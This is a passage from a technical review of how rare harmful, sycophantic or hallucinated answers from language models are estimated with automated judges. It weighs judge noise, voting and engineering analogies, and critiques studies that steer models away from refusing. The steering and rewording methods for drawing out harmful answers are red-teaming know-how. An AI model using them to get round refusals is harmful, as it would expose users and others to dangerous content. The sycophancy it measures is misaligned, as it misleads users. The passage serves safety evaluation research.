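All these figures assume that every harmless answer has the same small chance of being flagged. Suppose instead that one harmless answer in 500 has a 50% chance of being flagged on each call, and the others are never flagged. The false-positive rate for a single call is again 0.001, but taking the majority of any odd number of independent calls doesn't lower it, because those answers also have a 50% chance of being flagged by the majority.

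Yang and colleagues model cases between these extremes by letting the probability of an error vary between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1. They set its spread from the measured correlation ρ between calls. They tested the model on repeated votes by a single judge. It missed the observed accuracy by a median of 0.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.4 on another, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for a formula that assumes independent votes.

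Applied to the running example's false-positive rate of 0.001, the beta model gives these results for a majority of three:

| Correlation between calls | False-positive rate after the vote | False alarms per harmful answer from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.00027 | 2.7 |
| 0.66 | 0.00093 | 9.3 |

A correlation of 0.01, too small for most studies to distinguish from zero, leaves eleven times as many false alarms as full independence. At 0.66, about the lowest value Yang and colleagues found for repeated calls on one of their benchmarks, voting achieves almost nothing. But their judges were picking the better of two answers, so the correlation among false alarms on plainly harmless text could be quite different.

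### How consistent judges are

Judges seem to change their verdicts mostly on close cases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 language models pick the safer answer in each pair from a set of 2,303, and repeated the exercise at temperature zero. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from none for Mistral 8x7b to 5.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. They attribute the changes partly to the way servers batch requests, which can alter the numerical routines from one run to the next. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, so they change a verdict only when the judge has rated the two answers almost equally.

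*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight pairs and the other did so on ten, but each judge also had eight pairs on which more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. It took 11 votes to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and Yagubyan shuffled their order between trials, so some of the minority verdicts may reflect order instead of chance.

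If judges are inconsistent on harmless answers in the same uneven way, the running example understates how much a proposal can help and overstates how much voting can. A proposal can concentrate samples on a small group of borderline answers, but if the judge flags a harmless answer 40% of the time, a majority of three votes still flags it 35% of the time.

Yes/no labels give a more direct comparison than pairs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three models judge, in three separate runs, whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity (1 − f), by 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 points respectively. With random sampling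 turned off, the models were slightly less accurate than in an average single run. The small gains from voting suggest that most of the errors persisted from run to run.

The closest match to harmful-answer rates is in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Three judges labelled 141 answers from the AILuminate safety benchmark as safe or unsafe, under several wordings and with repeated calls. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and repeat-call noise less than 0.5%, because it averages out over many items. For individual verdicts, this noise was large and depended heavily on the topic, with a variance of 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes.

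A yes/no verdict with a flagging probability of 0.001, as for harmless answers in the running example, has a variance of about 0.001. Noise that hardly matters in an ordinary benchmark average could therefore ruin an importance-sampling estimate if it falls on heavily weighted answers. The benchmark gives no such weights, and 6% of its items are borderline or unsafe, so its noise may be concentrated in the kinds of cases that the target model rarely produces.

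Stable averages can hide this noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an identical comparison of two models and found that the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same outputs three times on a safety benchmark and found very small standard deviations in the averages. Such checks are reassuring when every item counts equally, but they are little help in judging an average in which five items out of 10,000 make up 92% of the total.

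Most consistency tests are also too small to detect the error rates that matter here. If a judge raises no false alarms on n harmless answers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless answers, and ruling out 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate in the running example, takes about 300,000. The *Judge Reliability Harness* by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), a testing tool from the RAND Corporation, includes a check that submits duplicates of each item and compares the scores. Its published trial used ten samples per test and ran this check on student essays, not on the safety benchmarks.

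A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability coefficient was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. The standard formula for averaging predicts that increase from 0.748, whether or not the scores are right. GPT-4 Turbo was the least consistent judge in the study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, but when they put an apology in front of an otherwise unchanged answer, it almost always wrongly called the apologetic copy safer.

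Newer judges have persistent errors too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts a judge needs to agree with human voters on which of two systems is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, and human voters often needed more. Claude Opus 5.5 did not match the human result on eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna did not match it on 16.

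Votes from different judges are less correlated than repeated votes from one judge, but they are not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among high-accuracy frontier models the correlation was 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones (1/0.56 ≈ 1.8). Panels that mixed frontier and open-weight models worked best.

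### More answers or more calls

An evaluator with a fixed budget can judge more answers or judge each answer more often. Let A be the variance between answers, Var_q[w(x)m(x)], and B the noise from a single call, E_q[w(x)²m(x)(1 − m(x))]. With n answers and R independent calls on each, the averaged estimate has variance

(A + B/R)/n

If only the judge calls cost money, one call per answer is best. For a fixed total number of calls, the noise term B/(nR) stays the same, but spreading the calls over more answers reduces A/n. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same trade-off for benchmarks, where repeats help only with the noise that depends on more than the total number of calls.

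Repeats become worthwhile when answers are expensive to generate. If an answer costs c and a call costs d, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

R = √(Bc/(Ad))

In the running example, B is about 2,400 times A, so with equal costs the best number of calls per answer is 49. At the same total cost, 49 calls per answer give 48% less variance than one call, and five calls give 40% less.

Repeats help much less on an ordinary safety benchmark. Messing projected that using three judges with three wordings each, and no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as a single judge and wording, and reduce the error by only another 5%. Changing the wording can also expose errors that repeating the same call does not, as it did in Zhang's experiment.

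These calculations concern how precisely the evaluator can estimate θ_J. A majority vote changes the quantity being estimated, so precision is the wrong basis for comparing it with a larger sample. If the false positives are independent, taking three votes per answer almost eliminates an elevenfold overestimate, which sampling more answers would not reduce.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among answers when some verdicts are noisier than others. For a weighted average, the number of calls on answer x should be proportional to w(x)√(m(x)[1 − m(x)]). In the running example, a harmless answer should get about a thousand times as many calls as a harmful one, because its weight is so much larger.

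The evaluator doesn't know the flagging probability m(x), but does know each answer's weight before calling the judge and can use it to plan extra calls. Adding calls only after a flag, and then averaging the verdicts, would bias the estimate downward. With one extra call, an answer with a small flagging probability m would contribute m(1 + m)/2 on average, roughly half of the correct value, m.

Pilot calls can help estimate m(x), though not at temperature zero. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that repeated evaluations at that setting can be nearly identical and so reveal little about the noise. It adds that if every judge keeps some bias, the true score cannot be recovered without further information. Human labels can supply that information, and the weights show which answers to label first. In the running example, only about five of the 4,505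 flagged answers have a weight near 2, and a person could read them in a few minutes.

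## Noisy scores and a threshold: failure probabilities in structural engineering

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the evaluator counts an answer as harmful if the score is above a cut-off, such as the 0.75 used with the StrongREJECT judge. Random error in the scores changes the judged rate, usually upwards, whereas random error in verdicts averages out. Structural engineers face the same problem when they use noisy simulations or measurements to estimate how often a structure fails.

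### The limit-state function

Engineers define failure with a limit-state function g(x), where x lists everything uncertain about the structure, such as the loads on it and the stiffness of its materials. If a building must not sway more than 50 mm, g(x) is 50 mm minus the sway under conditions x. The structure fails when g(x) is zero or less.

Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*, consider the case where nobody can observe g(x) directly. Each measurement or simulation returns g(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero. They distinguish two probabilities:

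noise-free failure probability = P(g(X) ≤ 0)

noisy failure probability = P(g(X) + ε ≤ 0)

In their simplest example, a structure fails when a random load exceeds its random strength. Strength minus load has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so the failure probability without noise is 0.00135. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the mean at 3 but raises the standard deviation to √2. The failure probability computed with noise is then 0.0169, more than twelve times as high.

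Brute-force sampling, importance sampling and subset simulation (which builds up a small probability as a product of larger ones) all converge to the noisy probability. The judged-rate identity explains why. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, a single reading at x indicates failure with probability

m(x) = Φ(−g(x)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z. This is the flagging probability of a judge that cuts a noisy score. For a safe structure close to the limit it is nearly one half, when the correct value is 0. The threshold has turned random error in the score into systematic error in the verdict, and averaging more verdicts does not remove it.

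Some importance-sampling methods use the same function deliberately. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes and extends one of these, the improved cross-entropy method. The method replaces the sharp threshold with Φ(−g(x)/σ) so that near-failures can help shape the proposal. It reduces σ in stages and computes the final estimate with the sharp threshold. With a noisy judge, the evaluator cannot set σ to zero.

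### How large the bias is

Suppose that a structure fails when a standard normal quantity exceeds 4, which has probability 0.0000317. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the measured probability to 0.000173. In a million cases, about 32 truly exceed 4. The noisy readings miss 11 of these and add about 152 false alarms. False alarms outnumber misses because far more cases lie just below 4 than just above it.

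Averaging several readings of each case before applying the threshold reduces the bias:

| Readings averaged per case | Standard deviation of the remaining noise | Measured probability | Excess over the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000173 | 447% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0000521 | 65% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.0000344 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0000323 | 2% |

Banks have a version of this problem. To estimate the chance of a large loss, a bank simulates many market scenarios, and within each scenario it may have to run further simulations to value its portfolio. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, derived the bias that results from averaging R noisy valuations and comparing the average with a threshold u. Let ψ(u) be the density of the noise-free losses at the threshold and v(u) the variance of a single valuation there. For large R, the bias is approximately

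−(1/2R) × the slope of ψ(u)v(u) at u

In the normal example, the formula gives a bias of 0.0000669/R. With 25 readings, that is 0.0000027, close to the actual bias of 0.0000028, but with one reading the formula gives less than half the actual bias.

The bias is upward if ψ(u)v(u) is falling at the threshold, as it usually is in the tail of a distribution. A judge's scores could be an exception. If the judge gives most harmful answers nearly the top score and hardly any answers a score just below the threshold, the density rises at the threshold and noise can lower the judged rate.

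The bias also depends on how sharply the score changes near the threshold. Pires and colleagues multiply g(x) by a constant, which leaves the noise-free probability unchanged. In their strength-and-load example with a noise standard deviation of 1, multiplying by 10 lowers the noisy probability from 0.0169 to 0.00142. As the constant approaches zero, the noisy probability approaches 0.5, because the outcome then depends only on the sign of the noise. A judge whose scores jump from low to high between harmless and harmful answers is therefore much less sensitive to noise than one whose scores rise gradually through the threshold.

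### The cost of repeated readings

When failures are rare, reading each case repeatedly takes a lot of work. In the normal example, brute-force sampling needs about 790,000 cases for a relative error of 20%, so reading each one 25 times would take about 20 million readings.

Gordy and Juneja calculate the best way to split a fixed budget between more cases, which reduce the sampling error, and more readings per case, which reduce the bias. As the budget grows, the number of readings per case should grow in proportion to its cube root, and the number of cases in proportion to its two-thirds power. If only the readings use up the budget, their formula gives about 18 readings per case for a budget of 20 million. A good importance-sampling proposal reduces the sampling error, which makes it worth taking more readings per answer.

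They also reduce the bias with a jackknife, a method that compares estimates from all the data with estimates from parts of it. In the simplest version, the evaluator applies the threshold to the average of all the readings and to the average of each half. The corrected result is twice the verdict from all the readings minus the mean of the verdicts from the two halves. In the normal example with 24 readings, this changes the estimate from 9% too high to less than 1% too low. The correction adds variance, and a single case can count as −0.5 or 1.5. Importance sampling can use such values, as it can the negative values of the corrected verdict.

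Taking extra readings only where the average is close to the threshold also saves computation. According to the summary in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026), halving the error takes eight times as much computation when every case gets the same number of readings. Concentrating readings near the threshold reduces this to about 5.7 times under certain conditions, and more elaborate schemes come close to the fourfold increase of ordinary sampling without noise.

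### Fitting the noise-free function

Pires and colleagues avoid most of the repetition by fitting a surrogate, a quick-to-compute approximation to g(x), to noisy readings at many different points. They use Gaussian process regression, which predicts g(x) from a weighted combination of the readings, generally giving the most weight to those from nearby points. The noise in neighbouring readings partly cancels, so single readings at many points can replace many readings at one point. The regression also gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

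They first tested this on the strength-and-load example. Without noise, 100 points were enough to recover the failure probability, but the higher noise levels required between 1,000 and 10,000.

To use fewer points, they added active learning, which chooses each new point on the basis of the readings so far:

1. Fit the surrogate to a small initial set of noisy readings.
2. Estimate the failure probability by subset simulation on the surrogate, which costs very little.
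3. Find the point where one more reading would most reduce the chance that the surrogate puts it on the wrong side of the threshold.
4. Take a noisy reading there, refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

If the surrogate predicts μ(x) with standard deviation τ(x), the chance of misclassifying x in step 3 is Φ(−|μ(x)|/τ(x)). If the prediction, its standard deviation and the standard deviation of the noise are all 0.5, this chance is 16%, and one more reading would reduce it to about 8%. Older selection rules assume that a single reading gives the exact value at a point. With noisy readings, they tend to return to the same small region and may miss other ways the structure can fail.

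Pires and colleagues ran each test 50 times. One standard test problem has two inputs, four separate failure regions and a noise-free failure probability of 0.00451. Another has a failure probability of 0.000976 and a function that is nearly flat around the threshold, which makes the noise harder to remove. In both, the estimates converged to the correct value after about 200 readings.

A more realistic test, on a model of a five-storey frame with 21 uncertain inputs, was less successful. The frame fails if its top sways more than 50 mm. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 mm, roughly the error of a GPS or camera measurement. The failure probability was 0.00507 without noise and 0.0170 with it. After 150 initial readings and 1,000 more chosen one at a time, the median estimate was 0.00726. This removed about four fifths of the bias but was still 43% too high. Choosing several at a time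 worked better, but Pires and colleagues could not determine why.

### Noise that belongs in the answer

Some randomness should stay in the failure probability. *Reliability analysis of non-deterministic models using stochastic emulators* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024) considers wind turbines, whose loads vary even when the average wind speed and turbulence are the same. A gust that breaks a turbine is a real failure, so the failure probability should include gusts, and brute-force sampling estimates that probability without bias. *AL-SPCE* (2025), from the same group, applies active learning to such systems, including a simulated disease outbreak.

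A language-model evaluation has both kinds of randomness. The target model's choice of answer is like the wind, and p(x) already accounts for it. The judge's fluctuations are measurement error, so the evaluator should try to remove them. The exception is a judge that also filters the model's answers in deployment, because the share of answers it blocks then depends on its noise.

### Averaging a judge's scores

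An evaluator whose judge gives numerical scores should average them before applying the cut-off. Suppose a harmless answer has a mean score of 0.6, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.75. A single score exceeds the cut-off 6.7% of the time. Averaging nine yes/no verdicts still gives a rate of 6.7% on average, but the mean of nine independent scores exceeds 0.75 only about three times in a million. A majority vote over the nine verdicts would flag the answer about 40 times as often as the mean score, because the verdicts don't include how far each score was from the cut-off.

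Averaging scores can be simple. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores for each response in a single call and takes their mean. However, it uses the means to pick the best of four responses and does not apply a cut-off.

The engineering method assumes that the average reading is correct, but a judge's mean score can be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score the quality of 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score every time on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Yet LLaMA's scores averaged 23.0 points above those of nine human raters, and Qwen's averaged 9.5 points above. The human raters agreed closely with one another. Averaging repeated scores could remove almost none of this error. The answers came from a very small language model,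 and stronger judges might do better.

In the normal example, a constant error of +0.5 in every reading would raise the measured probability to 0.000233, more than noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 does. Neither averaging nor a surrogate would change that figure, because both estimate how often the judge's mean score exceeds the cut-off.

### Modelling the score as a function of the answer

A surrogate for a judge would predict the score from features of the text. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for prompts. It fits a Gaussian process to a model's scores, using either other models' results on the same prompts or numerical representations of the text, and chooses which prompts to test next. On reasoning, safety and classification benchmarks, it estimated average scores to within 1% with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods.

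However, an accurate average score is of little use for estimating how often rare answers occur. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that occur once in 10,000 tries can change the average by at most 0.0001. ProEval also searches for prompts that score above a failure threshold, but this search doesn't estimate how often the target model produces failures. It models one score per prompt, whereas here the same prompt can lead to a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer on one in 10,000.

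Answers are also harder to model than structures. The frame had 21 inputs, and a slightly heavier load made it sway slightly more. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and changing one quantity in a recipe can make a dangerous procedure useless while barely changing the text's representation. A surrogate that smooths over such differences could hide real harm along with the noise. Pires and colleagues also tested only noise with constant variance, whereas the noise in the verdicts of Messing's judges depended heavily on the topic.

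A surrogate is therefore safer as a guide to sampling than as a replacement for the judge. It could help identify which answers the proposal should produce more often, or which are close enough to the cut-off to need repeated scores. If the final estimate still uses the judge's averaged scores and the correct importance weights, and the proposal can still produce every answer the judge might flag, a poor surrogate mainly wastes judge calls.

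## Steered proposal models: Angell and colleagues' estimates of harmful-answer rates

Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would output one particular rare token. This needs no judge, because a program can check which token came out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, conceded in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that this setting is unrealistic, since a filter could easily block a single token. It suggested using another model's yes-or-no verdict to define more complicated events. Angell and colleagues do this for harmful answers. Their estimates mostly agree with brute-force sampling, but both methods use the same judge to label answers, so the agreement is not evidence that the flagged answers are harmful.

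### The prompts and the judge

The quantity they estimate is the judged rate for a single prompt c:

θ_J(c) = Σ p(x|c) J(x, c)

They treat the judge as giving a fixed verdict on each answer, so random error does not appear in the definition.

The 313 prompts come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They ask for specific harmful information in six categories, including violence and disinformation, and leading models refused all of them when Souly and colleagues compiled the list. Angell and colleagues gave the prompts to five open models without jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals).

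Souly and colleagues also built the judge. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on about 15,000 answers scored by a larger automated judge rather than by people. It rates how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful aim, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer in their appendix, about forged passports, warns that forgery is illegal and then offers "general steps" for educational purposes. It scored 0.75, the minimum to count as harmful. Whether a careful expert would call it harmful depends on how much detail the steps contain.

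### A copy that refuses less

A language model computes each token in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by shifting these numbers as it runs, without retraining. Angell and colleagues shift them away from a pattern associated with refusing, and a single setting controls the strength of the shift. The steered copy gives harmful answers much more often than the target model. Stronger steering makes it give them more often, but also makes it behave less like the target model, so the importance weights become more uneven.

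Two adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target model. The first is mixing. At each step, the proposal draws the next token from a blend of the two models' probabilities:

q_mix = (1 − α) q_steered + α p

Every token then has at least α times the probability that the target model gives it, so the weight of an answer T tokens long cannot exceed (1/α)^T. For long answers this limit is too high to be of practical use. With α = 0.5 it is 1,024 for ten tokens and about 10^30 for a hundred. (Choosing between the two models once per answer, instead of blending them at every token, would cap all weights at 1/α.)

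The second adjustment is switching, in which the steered copy writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, p and q are equal and cancel, so the weight depends only on those first tokens. If the blend with α = 0.5 writes ten tokens before the switch, no weight can exceed 1,024, however long the answer is.

Switching also changes how much a judge's mistakes affect the estimate. Suppose the steered copy begins an answer with a promise to help, and the target model then takes over and either gives harmful instructions or backs out. Both answers have the same small weight, so a false alarm on the second adds little to the estimate. A false alarm on a plain refusal adds much more, because the target model refuses more often than the proposal does, and a refusal's weight is typically above 1. The running example gives every harmless answer a weight of about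 2, so every false alarm in it has a large effect.

### Choosing the proposal

A proposal has three settings, which are the steering strength, the mixing proportion α and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them by the cross-entropy method, the standard technique that Gao and Karniadakis extended for engineering problems. It looks for the settings that bring the proposal closest to the ideal one, here the target model's distribution restricted to flagged answers, and it uses importance sampling to find them:

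1. Draw k answers, each from a proposal with randomly chosen settings.
2. Judge each answer and compute its weight w(x) relative to the proposals that could have produced it.
3. For each candidate combination of settings φ, compute L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) Jᵢ log q_φ(xᵢ).
4. Keep the combination with the smallest L.

Unflagged answers add nothing to the sum because their verdict J is zero. The best settings therefore make the flagged answers most probable, with the most weight on those the target model is likely to give. Step 3 reuses the existing answers and needs only the probability that each candidate proposal assigns to them.

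Angell and colleagues ran this search on 10% of the prompts and used the winning proposal for all 313. They then compared it with proposals at various fixed steering strengths, using 500 draws per prompt. For every target model, the winning proposal's estimates had the smallest mean squared difference from the brute-force estimates.

Prompts with high rates probably dominate both the search and this comparison. The average of w(x)J for a prompt is its judged rate, so if the terms are simply added across prompts, as the formula suggests, a prompt with a rate of 0.1 counts a thousand times as much as one with a rate of 0.0001. Squared differences are also largest where rates are high. The selected proposal could therefore be excellent for prompts that often draw harmful answers but mediocre for those that rarely do, which are the prompts importance sampling is meant for.

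### Agreement with brute force

The main test compared 1,000 weighted draws per prompt with 10,000 brute-force draws. For most prompts the two estimates were close. Angell and colleagues conclude that importance sampling matches brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and that it can estimate rates near 0.0001 from 500 draws.

The brute-force figures are only a rough benchmark at such low rates. If 10 of 10,000 answers are flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018 (the paper misprints the upper end as 0.00018). With one flagged answer, the same calculation gives 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower.

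Angell and colleagues also left out every prompt for which brute force gave zero. This has two effects:

- It hides some possible failures. If importance sampling put a prompt's rate at 0.01 and brute force found nothing in 10,000 draws, one of them would almost certainly be wrong, but the comparison would not include that prompt.
- It biases the standard upwards. Among prompts with a judged rate of exactly 0.0001, about 37% would give no flagged answer and drop out. The rest would average 0.00016. At a rate of 0.00001, about 90% would drop out and the others would all have estimates at least ten times too high. A perfect method would seem to underestimate these rates.

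The reported saving also depends partly on how Angell and colleagues handled very small estimates. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates, which is undefined when either is zero, so they raised all estimates below one in a million to that value. Short brute-force runs often give zero for rare events. If the standard is 0.001, a zero counts as a thousandfold error, but it would count as a millionfold error if the floor were one in a billion.

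These problems concern the sampling. As for the judge, the agreement would be just as good if half the flagged answers were harmless.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a longer brute-force run of 100,000 draws per prompt on the model Qwen 3 4B. They took prompts that had drawn no harmful answer in 100 tries and tested which method best predicted whether a prompt would draw one in 100,000. Their method blends the model with a less safe version of itself, measures the rate at several blends where harm is common, and extends the trend to the original model. It matched brute force with up to 30 times fewer draws and did better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling drew from a version of the model with its refusals removed, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues used. A language model again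 judged all the answers, and if it wrongly flagged harmless answers at a rate of one in 100,000, about 63% of prompts that never drew a harmful answer would be counted as having drawn one.

### From 1.6% to 74.0% of prompts

Angell and colleagues got their most striking figures from brute-force sampling. They first generated one answer per prompt by always taking the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers per prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts with at least one flagged answer rose from 1.6% with the single answer to 74.0% with 10,000. They read this as evidence that models that look safe give harmful answers to many prompts if asked often enough.

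False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the judge flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a prompt that never draws a harmful answer still gets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The last column of this table gives the false-positive rate that would produce each model's result if none of its answers were harmful.

| Target model | Prompts flagged, one answer | Prompts flagged, 10,000 answers | False-positive rate that would suffice |
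|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.00053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 0.00013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 0.00010 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 0.00003 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 0.00002 |

The table also contains evidence that the judge's false-positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.0001, the judge would have flagged about 63% of prompts for Olmo-3-7B, but it flagged only 17.9%. If the rate is the same for all five models and all prompts, it can be at most about 0.00002, fifty times lower than in the running example. False alarms could then explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points.

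The judge's false-positive rate may well differ between models. Olmo might refuse in short stock phrases that the judge doesn't mistake for harmful answers, while Llama might more often hedge, digress or partly comply, which the judge could misclassify. A sevenfold difference in false-positive rates would be enough to produce both models' results even if neither gave any harmful answers.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that false positives don't explain all the flags. Llama-3.1-8B gave flagged answers to 11 of 100 prompts within 100 tries, while a false-positive rate of 0.00013 would have flagged only about one. Unless the judge repeatedly makes mistakes on particular prompts, some prompts therefore draw harmful answers fairly often. This is less certain for prompts first flagged only after thousands of draws, which account for most of the rise to 74.0%.

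The judge's published validation is not enough to determine whether its false-positive rate is as high as the rate in question, 0.0001. Souly and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. The answers that people rated completely harmless got an average score of 0.035, which is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 4.7% at the 0.75 cut-off. Even if all 1,361 answers had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the false-positive rate could still be about 0.002, twenty times the rate in question. The answers also came from older models, mostly under jailbreaks.

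Reading the flagged answers would be more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 232 prompts have at least one flagged answer, and a person would need to find just one harmful answer per prompt to confirm the count. The check is worthwhile because human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found only 1,437 harmful answers among 6,642, mostly responses to attacks, that the same judge had flagged at a lower cut-off.

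### An estimate of five in a trillion

Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to one prompt about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that rate, sampling directly from the model would take 200 billion draws, on average, to produce one harmful answer.

If such a figure came from 1,000 draws, the weights of all the flagged answers add up to five billionths, so Phi-4 is at least 200 million times less likely than the steered copy to produce each of those answers. But the judged rate also includes flagged answers that the steered copy did not happen to produce. Suppose that both models give a certain kind of flagged answer once in 100,000 tries. The judged rate is then at least 0.00001, two million times the estimate, yet 99% of samples of 1,000 would contain no such answer.

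The missing answers could easily be false alarms. The judged rate includes every harmless answer that the judge flags, so it can be five in a trillion only if the judge's false-positive rate is no higher than that. Showing directly that the false-positive rate is this low would take about 600 billion harmless answers with no flags. If the judge's false-positive rate on Phi-4's refusals is one in a billion, the judged rate is at least 200 times the estimate. A proposal that seldom refuses will seldom sample such errors. The aggressive proposal in the running example usually gave a low and stable figure because it missed the false alarms.

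The estimate could still be close to the true rate of harm if the proposal covers the harmful answers well and misses only the false alarms, but both conditions are hard to check. The safest interpretation is that the sample contained no flagged answer that Phi-4 is at all likely to give. In their plots, Angell and colleagues do not distinguish between estimates below one in a million. That limit on precision is more realistic, but still optimistic.

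For the same prompt, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero, which means only that the judge flagged none of the sampled answers. Wu and Hilton's method, which samples unusual prompts instead of unusual answers, has the same weakness. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the method often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest tokens and therefore returns zero. ARC's extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. No search could find an input that produces a given output, although the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

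### Sycophancy and hallucination

Angell and colleagues also tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (the invention of facts), two faults that can appear in answers to innocent questions. For each fault, they used 20 leading questions, two target models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and a copy steered towards the fault. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for the fault and again for coherence. An answer counted if both scores were at least 50.

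Importance sampling was at least as accurate as brute force at every sample size. As the theory predicts, its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two faults in these tests.

Requiring coherence makes sense for steered models, since strong steering can produce garbled text that still shows the fault, but it does not make the score for the fault more accurate. In one example, a user says that nine-to-five schedules are outdated and asks whether the model agrees. An answer that began "Many people share your opinion" and noted the schedule's limitations received the highest possible score for sycophancy, though some readers would call it an ordinary opinion.

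### Rewording the prompts

A more efficient way of estimating rates let Angell and colleagues study many more prompts. They asked the model Grok-3 to reword each StrongREJECT prompt in 25 ways. It refused to reword four prompts about biological hazards, which left 309 prompts and 7,725 rewordings.

Rewording a question often changed its estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose from 0.00000013 to 0.28 with the most harmful rewording. For the question about gender, Phi-4's rose from five in a trillion to 0.0015. The ratio between Phi-4's two estimates, about 300 million, means little because the lower estimate is so uncertain, but the higher one is large enough to check by brute force.

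Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to pick an overestimate, so Angell and colleagues checked the selected rewordings with new draws from the target models. On a subset of 100 prompts, they counted those that drew at least one flagged answer in 100 tries:

| Target model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

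This result is much harder to attribute to rare false alarms than the 74.0%. With a false-positive rate of 0.0001, the judge would wrongly flag only 1% of prompts at least once in 100 tries. For false alarms to explain the result, the judge would have to misjudge the answers to particular rewordings at a far higher rate than 0.0001, which is possible but would need its own explanation.

Some rewordings also changed the request, although Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent in meaning. In one original prompt, a user wants to "trick" a shop into giving a refund by disputing a credit card charge. The rewording leaves out the trick and asks for help proceeding legally. A model that answers the milder version more often is not necessarily inconsistent, and its answer is less clearly harmful.

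### Forecasts for unseen prompts

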